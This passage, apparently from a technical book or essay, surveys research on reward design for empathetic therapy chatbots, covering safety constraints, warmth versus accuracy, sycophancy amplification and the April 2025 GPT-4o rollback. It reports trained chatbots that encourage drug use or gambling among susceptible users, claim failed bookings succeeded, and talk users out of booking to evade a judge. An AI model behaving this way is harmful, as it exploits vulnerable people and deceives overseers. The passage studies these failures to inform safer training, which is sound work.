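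Training on empathy alone did not make Mistral less safe either, at least according to these judges, who ranked that version fourth for safety, above the original model. Leaving safety out of the training did mean missing a further improvement. The same judges rated GPT-4o as less safe than the original Mistral, a far weaker model, which is some reason to question whether their ratings measured safety.

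The safety gain shrank when the researchers added more criteria. Against the original Mistral, the model trained on empathy and safety won on safety by 69.8% to 29.7%. For the model trained on all six criteria, the split was 52.3% to 46.8%, which was not statistically significant. Beikzadeh and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to spreading the training signal over more objectives. A team that keeps adding desirable qualities to a reward can therefore unintentionally weaken its protection against harm.

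### The clinicians' verdict

Six licensed clinicians then compared the six-criteria model with the original Mistral on 100 of the test questions, without knowing which model had written which reply. They preferred the trained model on every criterion, though its lead was smallest on safety. When asked which reply they preferred overall, the majority chose the trained model on 64 questions and the original on about 27, and the rest were tied. This is the best evidence in the study because clinicians rather than GPT-5 made the judgements.

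It also shows that the simulated patients were too generous. In their overall preferences, they chose the trained model on practically every question.

The clinicians often disagreed. Fleiss' κ measures agreement among several raters, with 0 meaning chance agreement and 1 perfect agreement. It was 0.184 for safety and 0.048 for overall preference, with ties counted as a third possible answer. On questions where the vote on safety was not tied, each clinician matched the majority of the others 80% of the time, and GPT-5 matched the clinicians' majority 71.6% of the time. The clinicians therefore shared some judgement about safety, but not enough to treat any one clinician's label as the truth. Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists also disagreed about replies concerning suicide.

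The clinicians did not compare the empathy-only model with the one that had a safety margin. The evidence for a trade-off between empathy and safety therefore comes entirely from GPT-5's votes.

### Does training for warmth reduce accuracy?

Factual questions avoid some of these problems because they have known answers. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, *Nature*, April 2026) used such questions to test five models fine-tuned on warmer replies. The training data came from 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-4o rewrote the chatbot's replies in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the content the same. The test questions covered general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

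Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.43 percentage points on average, and by 8.6 points on the medical questions. The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and to 11 points when the user stated a false belief. Overall, the warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to affirm false beliefs.

Standard tests would have missed most of this, because the warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals, and all but the smallest scored about the same on tests of broad knowledge and mathematics.

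Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever the style of the data, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. These models' error rates ranged from 13 points lower to 3 points higher than the original models'. This suggests that the warm style caused the loss of accuracy.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute that explanation. They fine-tuned three smaller models on a larger set of the same kind of conversations, including a version with the original replies unchanged. Training on the unchanged replies also made the models less reliable. For Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on questions about common misconceptions fell by 9 points with both the original and the warm replies. They argue that the main cause was the mismatch between the training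 conversations and the test questions.

The two findings are compatible if small models are easier to damage. The cold-style control used models with at least 32 billion parameters, while Shi and colleagues used models of about 8 billion. Warmth also mattered in some of their results. When they built training data that matched the tests, all three models scored lower on honesty if trained to be warm everywhere than if trained to vary their tone with the type of question.

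Both groups mainly used supervised fine-tuning, which involves no reward. Shi and colleagues also did one preliminary reinforcement-learning run with a reward centred on empathy, in which empathy rose while factual recall and honesty fell. One run on one model is weak evidence, but it is the closest test of what PPO might do with such a reward.

None of these experiments tested therapy, but they are a warning for therapy chatbots, whose users are often sad and often hold false beliefs about themselves.

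### Putting safety into PPO as a weighted sum

The simplest way to include safety in PPO is to combine two scores into one reward. A preference model scores empathy, and a second model, the cost model, gives higher scores to more harmful replies. The reward is then

reward = empathy − ν · cost,

where ν is a fixed weight. The rest of the PPO loop stays the same. *Towards Emotionally Intelligent and Responsible Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes a reward of this type for emotional support. It adds points for engagement and emotional fit and deducts a fixed amount for any safety violation.

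This example returns to the user who has found a home for the dog and feels calm. The scores below are invented. A positive cost means the reply is unsafe.

| Reply | Empathy | Cost | Reward at ν = 0.5 | Reward at ν = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congratulates the user | 3.0 | 2 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Asks directly about suicide | 1.0 | −1 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Congratulates the user more warmly | 4.5 | 2 | 3.5 | 2.5 |

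At ν = 0.5, simple congratulations score higher than the question about suicide because their extra empathy outweighs the safety failure. A less safe reply wins whenever its lead in empathy is greater than ν times its extra safety penalty. Here the lead is 2 and the extra penalty is 3, so the less safe reply wins at any ν below two-thirds.

Raising ν to 1 makes the question score higher than the simple congratulations, but still lower than the warmer version. PPO searches for replies with higher scores, so a weight that was adequate for the replies a developer checked at the start may fail later in training. But if the weight is very high, the chatbot may learn to answer every complaint about a bad week with a crisis line number.

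MODPO has the same weakness, since its ideal policy also maximises a weighted sum. With equal weights, an empathy lead of 3 outweighs a safety deficit of 2. Beikzadeh and colleagues write that safety should remain a "hard constraint" and that including it in the reward stops models from pleasing patients at the expense of safety, but the formula doesn't guarantee this.

### A constraint with a changing multiplier

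Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, set a limit on harm instead of a fixed price for it. Their method looks for the policy with the highest average reward among those whose average cost stays within the limit. PPO still uses a combined score, but a multiplier, λ, replaces the fixed weight and changes during training. A simple version of the rule is

new λ = max(0, old λ + η · (average cost − limit)),

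where η sets the size of each change.

Suppose the limit is 0, η is 0.1, λ starts at 0.5 and the average cost of each batch of replies is 0.5. Then λ rises by 0.05 per batch and reaches 0.70 after four batches, at which point the question about suicide scores higher than the simple congratulations. If the chatbot then learns the warmer congratulations through PPO and the average cost remains above the limit, λ keeps rising. Once it passes 1.17, the question scores highest again. When the average cost falls below the limit, λ falls too, which helps to keep the chatbot from becoming needlessly cautious.

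A limit makes sense only if the cost scale has a meaningful zero, which ordinary preference scores lack. Dai and colleagues therefore asked crowd workers to label each reply as safe or unsafe in addition to comparing replies. They trained the cost model to give unsafe replies positive scores and safe ones negative scores. The labels also show when both replies in a pair are unsafe.

They compared this method with weighted sums at seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved one goal at the expense of the other, and the middle weights gave smaller improvements than the changing multiplier. After three rounds of training, with new adversarial prompts from the second round on, the share of replies that crowd workers flagged as harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. The test covered general harmful content in single exchanges, not therapy.

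### When the average hides a crisis

The limit applies to the average cost, so very safe replies can offset dangerous ones. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this safety compensation. In its example, two replies have costs of −10 and 5. Their average, −2.5, satisfies a limit of 0, but the second reply is still unsafe.

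This is a serious problem for therapy chatbots because crises are rare. Suppose two messages in a hundred are crisis disclosures, about the share of crisis and safety messages in PsyCoPref. If each of the 98 ordinary replies has a cost of −1 and each of the two replies to disclosures has a cost of 10, the average is −0.78, so the policy satisfies the limit even though it fails every person in crisis. λ then falls towards zero, and PPO goes back to optimizing for empathy alone.

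Peng and colleagues count the cost of every safe reply as zero, so that safe replies can't offset unsafe ones, and they never let the multiplier fall. They tested this method on Alpaca-7B, which Dai and colleagues had also used. GPT-4 judged 72.0% of the model's replies safe after this training, compared with 51.2% after Safe RLHF and 23.7% before either. The improvement is large, but GPT-4 still judged more than a quarter of the replies unsafe. These results can't be compared with Dai and colleagues' because the prompts and judges differed.

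Another approach is to test the limit again after training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm that returns a model only if it passes a statistical test on prompts kept out of training. Otherwise, the algorithm reports that it found no solution. The guarantee still covers only the average score from the cost model, and it assumes that later users write the same mix of messages.

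A developer could also set a separate limit for replies to crisis disclosures, so that good answers about exam stress could not compensate for bad answers about suicide. But someone would first have to identify those disclosures in the training data, including indirect ones such as the message about the dog.

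## A therapy chatbot trained on simulated users' approval

An average can obscure failures with a small group of users, just as it can obscure failures in a small number of crises. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a therapy chatbot to win the approval of simulated users. When nearly all of those users wanted sound advice, the chatbot learned to give it to them, but it also learned to encourage drug use, gambling or violence among the few others, because they rated such replies highly.

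Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings appeal to developers because they are free, can be far more numerous than paid judgements, and could help a chatbot adapt to each person. But people tend to rate a reply soon after reading it, long before they can know whether the advice helped.

### The simulated users and the training loop

The experiment started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters. Because of its safety training, the model initially handled the therapy conversations with almost no problems.

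Claude 3.5 Sonnet, another language model, wrote 76,800 starting situations on twelve problems, including smoking, overspending, social isolation and theft. Each situation included notes, supposedly from earlier sessions, on the user's age, job, history and character, and a message in which the user described the problem. The chatbot wrote a single reply, which ended the conversation.

A second copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct then played the user and rated the reply from 1 to 10. Its instructions described what this user wanted, such as approval for a spending spree, and said the user hated refusals and replies that felt scripted. The reward was the average of the ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave to each.

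To imitate user feedback in a real product, the researchers labelled the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth thumbs-down, and discarded the rest. They trained the chatbot on these labels with KTO, which learns from individual replies instead of pairs. The updated chatbot then talked to new simulated users, and the cycle repeated until the ratings stopped rising.

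At first every simulated user rewarded harmful validation. Within a few rounds the chatbot was encouraging users to act on their temptations, and it became more extreme as training went on. Some replies included practical advice for carrying out the user's harmful plan.

Williams and colleagues considered it unrealistic that all users would reward this, so they divided the users into two groups. Susceptible users, described in the notes as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, gave high ratings when it approved of the harmful behaviour. The others, described as independent, wanted it to advise against the behaviour.

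Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to single them out and behaved properly with everyone else. It was about as harmful to them as in runs where susceptible users were far more common. In a run with 10% susceptible users, the researchers took one man's message about being tempted to relapse after three days off a drug and changed only the character traits in his notes. The chatbot endorsed the relapse when the traits showed dependence on its guidance, but discouraged it and suggested alternatives when they showed openness to other ways of coping.

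Because a word like "gullible" is an obvious cue, the researchers tried other cues, this time with equal numbers of susceptible and other users. The chatbot learned even faster when the only difference between the groups was that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue. The researchers suspect that explicitly mentioning gullibility had made the safety-trained model more careful, which slowed its discovery of harmful replies that earned high ratings.

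### Why one average reward produces two behaviours

In this invented example, susceptible users rate encouragement 8 and caution 4, while other users rate them 3 and 7. If 2% of users are susceptible, the average ratings are as follows.

| What the chatbot does | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Encourages everyone | 0.02 × 8 + 0.98 × 3 = 3.10 |
| Is cautious with everyone | 0.02 × 4 + 0.98 × 7 = 6.94 |
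| Encourages only susceptible users | 0.02 × 8 + 0.98 × 7 = 7.02 |

Targeting gets the highest average rating. It beats caution by only 0.08, which a developer watching the overall rating could easily miss, but the reward includes no penalty for targeting. The average is the sum of one term for each group of users, and a policy that can distinguish the groups can maximise each term separately. If a smaller share of users is susceptible, the gain from targeting shrinks but never becomes a loss.

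The formula for the ideal KL-penalised policy leads to the same conclusion. The probability of a reply depends on its score for the user's message, including any notes about the user. The formula does not include the proportion of users who resemble this one.

In practice, a small group of users still has to supply enough examples for the chatbot to learn from. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Williams and colleagues argue that the number of these examples matters more than their share. If a product collected a million ratings, 2% would still be 20,000.

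The calculation changes if the chatbot cannot tell who is susceptible. With the same ratings, encouragement earns a higher average rating only when the chance that a user is susceptible is above 50%, so if 2% of users are susceptible, the chatbot should stay cautious with everyone. The researchers tested a similar case with equal numbers of both groups and identical opening situations, so the chatbot could tell them apart only from the rest of the conversation. The chatbot was harmful in 75% of its conversations with susceptible users. It was also harmful in 20% of its conversations with the others, because it mistook them for susceptible users, although they would have rated the harmful responses badly.

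### Safety data and an LLM judge as filters

The researchers mixed general safety data from two public preference datasets, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, into every round of training. Harmful encouragement fell only a little, even when this data made up 75% of the training examples. This is likely because a policy can fit both kinds of data by being careful in general but encouraging harm when the notes describe a dependent user.

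The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before each update. They tried versions of this filter with a simple instruction, a long list of principles, and a five-point harm scale, as well as one that used the rejected replies as negative examples. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly the best and none solved the problem.

In the therapy setting, the replies that passed the judge's filter were much less harmful than the chatbot's average reply, but the chatbot still became extreme. Suppose the chatbot calls a relapse understandable in one reply and gently questions it in another, and both pass the filter. If susceptible users rate the first reply higher, training makes the chatbot slightly more indulgent, and this more indulgent chatbot writes the next round of replies. By the end, the judge was rejecting almost every therapy conversation.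 Williams and colleagues conclude that removing harmful examples may not be enough if users consistently give higher ratings to the slightly worse replies among the harmless ones.

The same judge could instead block replies before users see them. That would have stopped most of the harmful therapy replies, but it would have left few replies to send to susceptible users.

The judge did worse in another of the paper's settings, where a booking chatbot used a tool that always failed and users disliked hearing about errors. Without a filter, the chatbot learned to claim that bookings had succeeded. The filter stopped these lies, but the chatbot learned to talk people out of booking instead. The judge failed to catch this, although its instructions explained that users could not see the errors and that hiding them was deceptive.

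### Standard tests and written reasoning

Williams and colleagues ran two common sycophancy tests and one test for toxic text. One sycophancy test checks whether a model changes a factual answer to match the user's stated belief, and the other checks whether it praises a poem or argument more when the user likes it. Training only on susceptible users had little effect on the scores. When 2% of users were susceptible, the therapy chatbot scored the same as the original model. Adding safety data improved the scores, but most of the harmful behaviour remained, so a developer who relied on these tests would have concluded that the safety data had worked.

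These tests contain no notes about a dependent user, so they never trigger the behaviour. A test with realistic therapy users could miss it too. If 2% of users are susceptible, and the chatbot encourages harm in 80% of its replies to them but never to other users, then 1.6% of all replies are harmful. A random sample of 50 conversations with one reply each would contain no harmful reply about 45% of the time. If all 50 were with susceptible users, about 40 of the replies would be harmful.

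A reader of the blog post asked whether the standard tests would detect the harm if the prompts included the cues. The reply was that the scores would probably be much worse, but the researchers had not yet tried it. *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops*, an audit of nine chatbots, does vary the user, simulating 30 combinations of vulnerability and intent. Across 810 conversations, the chatbots behaved in more concerning ways with vulnerable users than with the controls. The audit shows that testing by type of user can find problems that an average would dilute, but it doesn't establish that training on user ratings caused the difference between the two groups.

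Another possible safeguard is to read the reasoning that a model writes before it replies. Williams and colleagues trained a therapy chatbot without written reasoning, then asked it to plan its replies and justify its goals several times. Its reasoning almost always presented harmful advice as good for the user. Some of it gave the user's dependence as a reason for encouragement, and in rare cases the stated aim was to exploit that dependence. The researchers call the general pattern "RL-induced motivated reasoning".

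In an extreme case, the researchers added to the notes that thousands of doctors were certain the user would die if he took a particular drug. The chatbot advised against the drug in only one of 20 attempts. Its reasoning would have alerted a human reader in a case like this, but it almost never led the model to a safer reply. The researchers used an unusually insistent prompt because milder ones had produced only vague justifications, and written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its reply. A caring rationale is therefore not reliable evidence that the advice is safe.

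### How far the result reaches

An obvious objection is that all the ratings came from simulated users. Williams and colleagues reply that these users need to resemble only a small minority of real ones, since 2% was enough for targeting to occur, and that people do often reward agreement and short-term comfort. Repeatedly deploying such a chatbot to collect real ratings would be expensive and ethically doubtful. These arguments reasonably support the claim that targeting can happen, but they don't establish how often or how strongly real users would reward harmful advice.

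As evidence from real people, they cited *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), in which people had a few minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct. Wen and colleagues concluded that preference training had made the model better at convincing people without making it more accurate.

That support has since weakened. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) examined the study's code. Carroll was also a lead researcher on the therapy experiment. In one task, the model answered questions about a story, but the code cut the stories so short that 86–88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer. The preference model was given no story, so it could reward answers only for sounding right. After Chandna and colleagues supplied the full text, switched to a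 newer model and made some smaller changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training.

They corrected only one of the study's settings and did not repeat its human evaluation. They also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and note that training on users' feedback has led to misleading behavior in real products. Their critique does not address the therapy experiment, but the evidence now depends more on simulation than it seemed to in 2024.

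A model normally has no information about the paid rater who will judge its reply, so it can learn tricks that work on raters in general but cannot single out a gullible one. But a therapy app that keeps notes on its users gives the model the information it needs to target gullible users.

The therapy conversations were also limited to one reply, so they could not show harm that builds up over weeks. Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten turns, but training became unstable and harm did not increase significantly compared with one or two turns. They expect better training methods to make long conversations riskier. In one result that fits this expectation, the chatbot struggled to tell the groups apart in one turn when the opening message gave only faint cues, but did so easily in two.

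An eight-billion-parameter model was also small, even in 2024, but the researchers found the same rise in harmful behaviour in Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. They used KTO rather than PPO, but they argue that imperfect feedback causes the harmful behaviour and that stronger optimisers should make it worse. In early trials, a simpler method that only imitates the highest-rated replies had given similar results. Neither check involved PPO or a much larger model.

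### Repeating the experiment with GRPO

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, repeated the therapy experiment with GRPO, a PPO variant that compares several replies to the same message. They trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on equal numbers of susceptible and other users, and measured how much more each model encouraged harm with susceptible users than with the others.

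Larger models were much less harmful, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and this difference. Two seven-billion-parameter models without safety training were about as harmful as the smallest safety-trained ones, so the protection seems to come from safety training and not from size alone.

Eshuijs and colleagues suggest that the training method may partly explain why their result differs from the earlier one. The KTO procedure picks the highest-rated replies from a large pool of conversations, so even a rare harmful reply can enter the training data. GRPO could reinforce only the five replies the model generated for each message, and a well-trained model may almost never produce a harmful one. The choice of optimiser could therefore matter more than Williams and colleagues expected.

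Cautious replies could also earn high ratings. In the therapy setting, asking the user a question raised the simulated rating, and the larger models' best-rated replies to susceptible users were less harmful than the smaller models'. In my invented ratings above, every cautious reply to a susceptible user gets a 4, which leaves out this possibility.

But the pattern reversed when users asked a general-purpose chatbot whether to try something harmful for the first time. Larger models were then more harmful, with a correlation of 0.81. Presenting the chatbot as a therapist was enough to remove this correlation. To get close to the protective effect seen in the therapy setting, the researchers also had to state the user's vulnerability explicitly and remove differences in how the two groups wrote. Larger models appear to respond more safely to an explicit warning about a vulnerable user, but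 they are also better at detecting a validation-seeking tone and exploiting it. This is a risk for people who discuss their problems with a general assistant, which may have no such instructions or warnings.

Most of the seven safety benchmarks compared with the results predicted harm poorly. A sycophancy test predicted it well for the general-purpose chatbot but not for the therapy one. Early behaviour was also a poor predictor, since one four-billion-parameter model showed no increase in targeting for the first half of training, then overtook the two smallest models in its family. Each run used only 600 training samples, so some of the larger models that did not develop targeting might also have done so with more training.

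### When the chatbot cannot see what users want

Real users rarely say that they want validation. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when this wish stays hidden. They used RLVER, a published method for training empathetic chatbots that rewards the chatbot based on a simulated user's emotional state at the end of a conversation. In RLVER's standard set of simulated users, 24.6% privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong.

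The researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter model with GRPO and varied this share from zero to 50%. They then tested it on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. The community had judged half the posters to be at fault. The researchers counted how often the chatbot told posters they were not in the wrong, without naming any fault of theirs.

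The original model endorsed 34% of the at-fault posters in this way. Training without validation-seekers barely changed that figure, but each ten-point increase in their share raised it by three to four percentage points. The chatbot became more willing to endorse posters whether or not they were at fault, though it still distinguished the two groups as well as before.

A variation on the earlier calculation suggests why. Suppose that validation-seekers always rate endorsement 4 points above candour, while ordinary users rate candour higher, by 1 point when the user is slightly at fault and by 4 when the fault is serious. If the chatbot can't tell the two kinds of user apart, endorsement gets a higher average rating than candour for slight faults once validation-seekers exceed 20% of users, and for serious faults once they exceed 50%. As their share grows, endorsement spreads from slight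 faults to serious ones.

Asking the chatbot for honesty made little difference. In the runs with the two larger shares of validation-seekers, endorsement rose by 11 points among at-fault posters who asked to be told directly if they were wrong, and by 13 points among those who didn't ask. When the researchers revealed users' goals during training, the chatbot largely went back to targeting particular users, as in the 2024 experiment. It endorsed at least 96% of posters seeking validation, whether or not they were at fault, and was harder on at-fault posters with other goals.

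Zhang and colleagues also tested six publicly released versions of empathetic chatbots, including two that RLVER's developers had trained with PPO. Five of the six, including both PPO versions, were more likely than their starting models to endorse at-fault posters who asked for honesty. This is the closest evidence on PPO, but the versions differ from their starting models in several ways. The researchers' advance prediction about two of the six held for only one, and the test concerns blame in everyday disputes, not clinical risk.

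Replacing the emotional score with a language model's rating of the whole conversation did not remove the effect. The rating model had no access to users' hidden goals, but it did have their reactions to each reply. Penalizing endorsement gave inconsistent results across training runs.

Leaving validation-seekers out of the simulated users kept the model at its original level. To do the same with real ratings, a developer would first have to identify these users, and in this study their opening messages were only weak clues.

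## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: user ratings and sycophancy

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, giving user ratings a larger role in its training. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

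### What changed in the reward

OpenAI published two explanations. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April), it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The second, published three days later, described the training.

ChatGPT's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. It also changed how the model used memory and added newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

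An invented example shows how two changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Suppose the primary signal gives a candid reply 1.0 and a flattering reply 0.6, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.2 and 0.9. If a developer adds the thumbs signal at half weight, the candid reply still scores higher, by 1.10 to 1.05. If the developer instead cuts the primary signal's weight to 0.8, the candid reply scores higher by 0.80 to 0.48. With both changes, the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.93 to 0.90.

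OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and neither account gives figures that separate the effect of the thumbs data from the effects of the other changes. The explanation is plausible and comes from the people who had the data, but it is weaker evidence than an experiment removing one change at a time would be.

### Why the tests did not stop the release

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, although OpenAI also checked answers to questions about suicide and health. No test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were studying emotional reliance and models that mirror their users, but their work was not yet part of that process.

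OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their responses with those of other users. The people who tried it seemed to like it. But these tests rely on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The thumbs ratings were also part of the new reward, so a model that had learned to win approval at the expense of candour was likely to do well. The test had no independent measure of sycophancy, comparable to the second score that Gao and colleagues needed to see quality fall while the score used in training rose.

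The best warning came from experienced staff whom OpenAI asks to talk with each new model. Some of them reported that this one felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody had explicitly asked them to look for. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable numbers over these impressions, and later called that the wrong decision.

OpenAI said that under its new rules, problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, could block a release "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. It also promised to announce even small updates and explain their known limitations. It had released the April update without much notice because it expected the change to be subtle.

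OpenAI also acknowledged that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that such use had not been a primary focus. The new rules still depend on someone recognising the problem. A tester who talks with a model for an afternoon can notice flattery, but would find it harder to notice that the model tends to support decisions people regret a month later.

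### How a slight preference becomes a common reply

Training can make flattery common even if raters prefer it only slightly. Suppose the starting model answers a certain message with a sycophantic reply 10% of the time and a candid one 90% of the time, and the preference model scores the sycophantic reply 0.2 higher. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap means raters choose the sycophantic reply over the candid one about 55% of the time.

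With β at 0.1, the ideal KL-penalised policy multiplies the odds of the sycophantic reply by exp(0.2 / 0.1), or about 7.4. Its new probability is

(0.10 × 7.4) / (0.10 × 7.4 + 0.90) = 0.45.

A reply that the model used to give 10% of the time now appears almost half the time. With the same scores, a sycophantic reply that started at 1% would reach only 7%, and one that started at 50% would reach 88%.

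Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the general condition. They consider messages that state or imply a false belief, and divide the possible replies into those that endorse the belief and those that do not. Training towards the KL-penalised optimum makes endorsement more common exactly when

average of exp(r/β) over endorsing replies > average of exp(r/β) over the other replies,

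where each average weights replies by how often the starting model writes them. If β is large, so that training changes the model only a little, the comparison comes down to which group has the higher average reward.

When β is small, a few very high scores can decide the outcome. Suppose every candid reply scores 0.1, while nine in ten endorsing replies score 0 and the tenth, which flatters skilfully, scores 0.5. The endorsing replies average 0.05, so a developer comparing the averages would expect training to favour candour. At β = 1 it does, and endorsement falls from 10% of replies to 9.7%. But at β = 0.1 endorsement rises to 39%, and almost all of it is skilful flattery.

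The gap in reward must come from the preference data. Shapira and colleagues show that, if the Bradley-Terry model holds, the direction of the gap depends only on comparisons between an endorsing reply and a candid one. They also suggest that the problem may be worse when the person who wrote the message rates the reply, because that person may hold the false belief and so may see agreement as accuracy. They did not test this, but thumbs ratings in ChatGPT come from the users who wrote the messages, whereas the contractors who ranked replies for InstructGPT mostly judged answers to other people's prompts.

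The researchers tested how often publicly available preference models score agreement above correction, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. They generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with the models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions.

They then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies made agreement more frequent on questions where the preference model tended to score agreeing replies higher, and less frequent on the others. A model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than its supervised fine-tuned counterpart. These questions had known answers, and a preference model has less information to judge a reply by when the user is mistaken about, for example, a sister's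 motives.

### A penalty on agreement

The proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty, λ, from the reward of any reply that endorses a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing endorsement is

λ = β · log(average of exp(r/β) over endorsing replies / average over the other replies),

or zero if this figure is negative. In the first example λ is 0.2, which cancels the sycophantic reply's advantage and keeps its probability at 10%. In the example with the skilful flattery it is about 0.18, even though the average rewards suggest that no penalty is needed. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the policies no more sycophantic than the starting model, this correction gives the one closest to the policy that ordinary training would have produced. In that sense it gives up as little as possible of what the model learned from the other preferences.

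They have not trained a model with it, but they point to an earlier experiment by Papadatos and Freedman. In that experiment, subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy when a program chose the best of several replies.

Even a perfect version would leave the model as sycophantic as it was at the start. Calculating a separate penalty for every message would also be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues propose a single penalty that holds only the average steady. This penalty has the same weakness as the average limit in *Safe RLHF*.

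The penalty requires a program that can recognise endorsement and someone who knows which beliefs are false. Therapy makes the second requirement harder to meet, because one spouse's account of a marriage usually isn't enough to tell which beliefs are false. Shapira and colleagues warn that endorsement is often implicit and hard to tell from neutrality, and that a policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit its errors. For example, the policy might stop writing "you're right" and start asking questions that assume the user is right.

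### How much do people reward sycophancy?

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) is the standard early evidence, and found sycophancy in five AI assistants. In the human preference data it analysed, replies that matched the user's beliefs were more likely to be preferred, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) examined sycophancy about personal conduct rather than factual claims. The study first measured how often 11 leading models affirmed what a user had done or planned to do. On general requests for advice, the models did so 48% more often than people who answered the same questions. On 2,000 Reddit posts about disputes where the community had judged the poster to be at fault, the models affirmed the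 poster 51% of the time.

The technology news site The Decoder describes an exchange from the study in which someone asked whether it was all right to have left their rubbish hanging on a tree in a park with no bins. The top-voted human answer explained that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o's answer described the person's intention to clean up as "commendable" and the lack of bins as unfortunate.

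Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States then tested the effects of such answers. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them to be at fault, and read a reply that affirmed or questioned their behaviour. In the third, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The sycophantic chatbot in that experiment affirmed users about as often as leading commercial models do.

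| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with warm or neutral style | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, with reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The figures compare people who received a sycophantic answer with people who received a candid one. The effects were smaller in the live chat, the experiment closest to ordinary use. In all three experiments, participants rated the sycophantic answers as better, trusted the source more, and were more inclined to use it again. A developer who rewards approval or return visits therefore rewards sycophantic answers, which made people less willing to apologise.

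The 2025 preprint of the same title offers a possible reason for the drop in willingness to make amends. The sycophantic model was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider their point of view. This finding was exploratory. All three experiments measured what people said they intended to do, not whether they later apologised.

A larger analysis by researchers at Meta weakens the idea that raters simply like agreement. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) took three sets of human comparisons and separated cases where the user's claim was sound, so that agreeing was appropriate, from cases where it was not. The table shows how often raters preferred the more agreeable reply minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

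| Dataset | Who chose the reply | All comparisons | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| HH-RLHF | Crowd workers playing the user | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the two replies were most often equally agreeable. Much of the preference for agreement also appeared where the user had a point. The worrying figure is the 23.4 for Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers in their own conversations. This fits the suggestion that people are poor judges of replies about their own mistakes, though the datasets differ in many other ways, including models and topics. Community Alignment's annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable reply in such cases, so the bias toward agreement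 is not inevitable.

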